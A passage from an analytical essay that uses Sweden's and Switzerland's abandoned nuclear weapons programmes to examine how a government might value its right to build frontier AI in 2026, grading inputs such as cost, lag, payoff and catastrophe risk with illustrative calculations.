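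The Swedish planners came closest to testing the programme's value when they compared its cost with the defence budget. The comparison showed that Sweden could pay for the weapons, but not whether they were worth having. That also depended on whether they would prevent an invasion or make an attack more likely, so a programme taking 2.7% of the budget could be a waste and one taking 20% could be worthwhile.

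Even in words, the Swedish military did not describe the benefit of nuclear weapons consistently. *The Swedish Defense Doctrine*, a review of work by the historian Wilhelm Agrell, summarises his analysis of the Supreme Commander's 1962 plan for the armed forces. Agrell found that the plan's account of the threat implied that only nuclear weapons would be an effective defence, while its recommendations assumed that conventional forces could succeed. An analyst would have valued the option highly based on the account of the threat, but might have valued it at almost nothing based on the recommendations.

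Neither Sweden nor Switzerland seems to have calculated what it would lose by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The loss was probably small by then, because both had already let their option to build nuclear weapons weaken. Sweden had stopped funding work to keep its option ready two years before it signed, and Switzerland had rejected its main weapons research budget five years before.

The treaty could also restrain a state's rivals, a benefit that none of these estimates includes. Swiss planners worried most about a nuclear-armed Germany, and West Germany signed in the same month as Switzerland. If Switzerland's signature helped even slightly to keep West Germany in the treaty, Switzerland may have gained more from that than it lost by giving up a programme it had never started. The timing is only suggestive, but it fits the case in which a state needs no compensation because its rival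 renounces too.

### Cost and the other explanations

Cost alone does not explain Sweden's decision. The 1962 study found that the country could afford the weapons, and the government later refused sums as small as 6 million kronor. Cole argues that Sweden could not pay for a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons at the same time. That may be true of the national budget as a whole, even though the weapons would have taken at most 5% of defence spending, because supporters of welfare and of conventional forces would have resisted any cut. The argument is therefore as much about which groups had the most influence as about cost.

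Party politics explains the timing better. The split among Sweden's Social Democrats produced the 1958 compromise, and growing opposition in the early 1960s made it risky to ask parliament for more. But public opposition cannot be the common cause in both countries, because Swiss voters left their government free to continue and it still did not spend the money. In 1962 they rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons by 537,138 to 286,895, and in 1963 they rejected a proposal to require a referendum before the army could acquire them, by 451,238 to 274,061.

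American influence affected both the cost and the benefit of building nuclear weapons. In Sweden, cheap uranium took away the civilian programme that would have shared the cost. Swiss military plans also depended on civilian progress, unlike those of the great powers, according to a passage quoted by Cerutti. *Sweden Without the Bomb* (Cole, 1994) describes a Swedish belief that the American nuclear umbrella over NATO somehow covered Sweden too, although Sweden was not a member. A state that expects another to deter its enemies gains less from its own weapons, but Sweden had no treaty with which to enforce American protection.

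The Soviet Union warned Sweden that a "neutral" nuclear deterrent could not exist, and Swedish leaders came to think that nuclear weapons would make their country a more likely target in a war between the superpowers. The planners never put a value on the weapons' benefits, and if the leaders were right, part of that value was negative. Better estimates of the cost of reactors and heavy water would not have revealed this.

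Accounts differ on how much pressure the Swiss faced. The Swiss National Museum says pressure from the superpowers obliged Switzerland to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stussi-Lauterburg finds signs of American unease from 1961, but thinks the American campaign for a treaty was probably aimed less at Switzerland itself than at the example it might set. The Mirage affair alone is enough to explain the refusal of research money in 1964.

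*The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010) attributes Sweden's decision to a combination of factors, including public opposition, American policy, stronger international norms against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the tension between civilian energy goals and freedom of action. This tension is the closest to an option calculation, because planners wanted the cheapest fuel for the civilian programme, but the military option required fuel that nobody could inspect. Norms probably mattered more to Sweden's signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 than to the 1966 budget decision, which the government made before the treaty existed.

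## Which inputs can be estimated for a frontier AI programme

Swedish and Swiss planners could cost a reactor in detail, but they never put a value on the bomb. A government valuing its right to build frontier AI in December 2026 would have much the same problem. It could find good figures for the pace of AI progress and usable figures for cost, but very little on what success would be worth.

In this section, an input is measurable if public data would lead most analysts to similar figures, boundable if the data rule out some values but leave a wide range, and a matter of judgement if analysts could defend almost any figure.

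### The cost of reaching the frontier

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed and $2 an hour per chip, 10^26 operations would take roughly 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Switzerland's open model, Apertus, took more than 10 million chip-hours of public supercomputing time, Tech Policy Press reports.

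Many governments could afford $140 million for a single run, but that figure leaves out most of the cost of a programme. It may not even cover the best models, because "most" of the year's models need not include the strongest, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and engineers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, almost 300 times the cost of the single run.

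Part of the $40 billion pays for serving customers, which a national programme could do on a smaller scale. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training. If training takes the same share of this year's $40 billion, it costs about $17 billion. The roughly $3 billion that South Korea has set aside for its frontier project may be too little. The cost can therefore be bounded, but the range runs from a few billion dollars to tens of billions a year. As with Sweden's bomb, much of the range comes from differences in which costs planners include.

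Building data centres would cost more at the start than renting chips. The largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

The cost of waiting depends on the state's target. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so a state that wants to match the leaders will pay more each year it waits. A state that wants only today's capability will pay less by waiting, because training methods improve and chips get cheaper. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives an example in which a laboratory's computing power quadruples every year. If the laboratory starts a year late, it can follow the same research path with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half.

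Kaplan's figure is less encouraging for a newcomer than it looks. If Anthropic needed so little computing power, its methods probably account for much of its lead, and a government cannot buy those from a supplier. backslashN concludes from the same figure that treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters will be harder to enforce. If so, a state should expect less protection from a rival's promise to renounce its programme.

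### Time to build and the cost of a pause

No state has built a frontier model, so estimates of the time needed to build one come from countries that are already close. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites the AI Futures Project's judgement that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A newcomer would need longer. South Korea's frontier project is due to start 21 months after the launch of its national programme, and the main training will come after that. The record therefore supports a lower bound on the time to build, but no upper bound.

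The data on how fast a paused programme falls behind are much better. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the frontier's time horizon roughly triples during a six-month pause and grows about tenfold during a year's pause. METR (2026) reports that the doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025, so a programme that paused for a year then would have missed slightly more than a threefold increase.

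The doubling time can be estimated more reliably than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a 10% error in the doubling time, the horizons would grow between eightfold and thirteenfold in a year. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had biased the results by recruiting stronger people for the harder tasks.

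A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon on METR's tasks need not make it ten times as useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A government can measure how fast a paused programme falls behind on benchmarks, but it must estimate for itself how much value it would lose with each month of lag.

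### How open models change the cost of a pause

A state that resumes after a pause can start from the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) instead of its old model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

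How far open models lag depends on the measure. Epoch AI finds that they have been four months behind on average since January 2026 on its own capability index. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot train for. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. A cautious government might plan for a gap of three to ten months.

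Spending is a poor guide to the capability gap between the United States and China. Private AI investment in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and a reported $12.4 billion in China, according to the Stanford AI Index, which Brookings cites. The Chinese figure probably leaves out much state funding. Still, with far less private investment, China produced a model about three months behind the public frontier.

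Rapid progress makes it more expensive to catch up after a pause. Good open models reduce that expense, but they also reduce what a national model would add. Suppose a national model at the frontier would be worth 120 and each month of lag costs 4 to make up. After a year's pause without open models, catching up costs 48, so the right to resume is worth 72. An open model three months behind the frontier cuts the cost to 12, which raises the value of the right to 108. But if the open model already gives the state 80 of the 120 at no cost, a national model adds only 40, and the right is worth 28.

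If the open model supplied only 20 of the 120, the right would be worth 88, more than it would be without the open model. In this example, open models lower the value of the right if they supply more than 36. They are most likely to do so for a state that mainly wants better public services and productive firms. A state that wants military superiority gains less from a model its enemies can also download. For companies, the research firm SemiAnalysis considers the possibility that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and reduce frontier developers' profits.

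A downloaded model does not come with the methods or engineers needed to train its successor. The supply of open models could also stop, because a treaty that halted frontier development would probably restrict open releases too. A state that expects open models to keep its restart costs low should check whether its own treaty would forbid them.

### Volatility when one event dominates

Analysts usually estimate volatility from past price movements. Anthropic's shares have traded for only a few weeks, but a longer record would help little if most of the uncertainty came from one large event. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a breakthrough that multiplies a programme's value. The chance of ten years without one is 0.99^10, or about 90%. An analyst using those ten years of prices would see only ordinary movements and conclude that the programme was fairly safe.

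Even the correct volatility would not give the right price. The two illustrative programmes below both have an average value of 100 and a standard deviation of 40.

| Cost of building | Right to build if the programme is worth 140 or 60, with equal chance | Right to build if it has a 1% chance of being worth 498 and is otherwise worth 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 130 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 0 | 3.0 |

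An analyst who treats the rare breakthrough as ordinary volatility values the right at almost four times its true worth if the programme costs 110, but considers it worthless if the programme costs 200, when it is actually worth 3. For many states, a frontier programme resembles the more expensive case, because they would build one only if AI proved far more important than it is now.

Expectations about such an event can change within weeks. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then calculated from a new METR report that AI had already reached that speedup (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff, in 2027.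 The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

A large revision to a forecast can be a mistake. In January 2026 the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November, METR had found that public models reached up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, close to her original forecast, though the two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable.

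An analyst should put a large event into the decision tree as a separate branch, with its own probability and payoff, and use volatility only for ordinary movements in value. The analyst may be able to estimate that volatility from share prices, but has to judge the event's probability and payoff.

### How long the option lasts

The arrival of AI able to automate all white-collar work could end a latecomer's chance to build. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that such AI will arrive before 2028. If its arrival would shut out newcomers and the yearly risk stays constant, the option to build has a 16–47% chance of lasting two years.

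Such a short life greatly reduces the value of waiting. In McDonald and Siegel's model, with volatility at 20% and both rates at 4%, the value of the right to start a programme worth exactly its cost falls from 25% of that cost to between 5% and 8%. A state that accepts these forecasts should therefore ask for much less to give up a right whose value depends on waiting.

Open models have repeatedly matched earlier closed ones within months. If that continues, a state could still build a competitive model after the breakthrough, when it might need one most. There is not yet evidence to show whether laggards will keep catching up when AI does most of the research, so estimating how long the option lasts still requires judgement.

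### The chance of success and the risk of catastrophe

Private companies built all the leading models, so there is no successful national programme from which to estimate a chance of success. Failures would provide little information either. If five comparable programmes had all failed, a success rate as high as 45% would still be consistent with that record at the 95% confidence level, because the chance of five failures in a row would be 0.55^5, or about 5%.

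A national frontier project needs good engineers, but Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that it must also survive American coercion and opposition at home. If the engineers had a 60% chance of success, the chip supply a 70% chance of holding and the funding an 80% chance of lasting, the programme would have about a 34% chance of success, assuming the three were independent. A government can estimate each of these probabilities more carefully than the overall one, but each estimate is still a matter of judgement.

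Estimates of catastrophe risk range from medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers to the AI Futures Project's 75%. Evaluators can say more about existing models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR relied partly on private data, and its finding does not apply to stronger future models. A state considering a frontier programme needs to know how much risk those models would add, which is a matter of judgement.

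### Evidence that developers withhold

METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to assess how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They write in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

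Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. An outside government would want the progress estimates to work out its costs, the bottleneck details to estimate its time to build, and the forecasts to judge how long its option would last. METR's published estimate is that Anthropic's scores on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

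Public and private versions of the same document can also give different impressions. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A foreign government with only the public version would probably have underestimated the speedup.

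Some AI companies are disclosing more. Kaplan published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, because OpenAI's chief scientist had published OpenAI's a month earlier. This measure does not cover the later training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Where companies disclose little, outside estimates span wide ranges. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Google DeepMind has computing power equivalent to 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips.

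A government that asks another state to renounce a frontier AI programme could offer it this evidence during negotiations. But the evidence would help that state build a programme if the talks failed, which is the reason Anthropic gave for withholding it. An independent evaluator with access to several laboratories could give both governments its estimates without the underlying details. Both governments would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, as readers of METR's report do.

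### The input that changes the answer most

In this illustrative example, a programme costs 100 and has a 30% chance of success. Success pays 1,000 if AI proves transformative and nothing otherwise. There is a 50% chance that AI proves transformative and, separately, a 50% chance that the state learns this in time to build. It builds only if it learns in time that AI is transformative, so its right is worth

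0.5 × 0.5 × (0.3 × 1,000 − 100) = 50.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input, with its original value | Lower input | Value of the right | Higher input | Value of the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (100) | 50 | 62.5 | 200 | 25 |
| Chance that the programme succeeds (30%) | 10% | 0 | 50% | 100 |
| Chance that AI proves transformative (50%) | 35% | 35 | 65% | 65 |
| Chance that the news comes in time (50%) | 16% | 16 | 90% | 90 |
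| Payoff if AI proves transformative (1,000) | 200 | 0 | 5,000 | 350 |

The payoff in the transformative case affects the answer most, as the best payoff did in the staged tree. Even if success were certain, the value of the right would rise only to 225, whereas the evidence available in 2026 rules out neither a payoff of 200 nor one of 5,000.

Catastrophe risk comes next, because it can eliminate the loss from renouncing. If building added a 2% risk of a disaster in which the state would lose 10,000, the expected loss of 200 would cancel the expected gain from building, so the state would lose nothing by renouncing.

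More openness from developers would narrow the estimates of cost, time and perhaps the chance of success. It would narrow the payoff estimate much less, because the payoff depends on how a country would use such a model and what its rivals would have. The ministers who would use the model are better placed to estimate the payoff than any laboratory. The table gives a grade for each of the eight inputs.

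| Input | Grade | Evidence in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching the frontier | Boundable | About $140 million for one run of 10^26 operations; close to $40 billion a year for all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | The cost of discovering methods that developers keep secret |
| Time to build | Boundable from below | About a year for a close rival if the frontier stands still; longer for a newcomer | A completed national programme |
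| How fast a paused programme falls behind | Measurable on benchmarks | Time horizons double about every 3.6 months; open models are three to ten months behind | What each month of lag costs in practice |
| Chance of success | Judgement | No national programme has reached the frontier | A relevant record of successes and failures |
| Volatility | Judgement | Share prices show ordinary movements only | The probability and size of a rare large event |
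| Payoff | Judgement | Benchmark trends far exceed observed performance on real work | The value of a national model if AI proves transformative |
| Catastrophe risk | Judgement | Estimates from 5% to 75% | The risk that one state's programme would add |
| How long the option lasts | Judgement | Forecasts of decisive advances by the end of 2027; open models still catching up within months | Whether latecomers can catch up once AI does most of the research |
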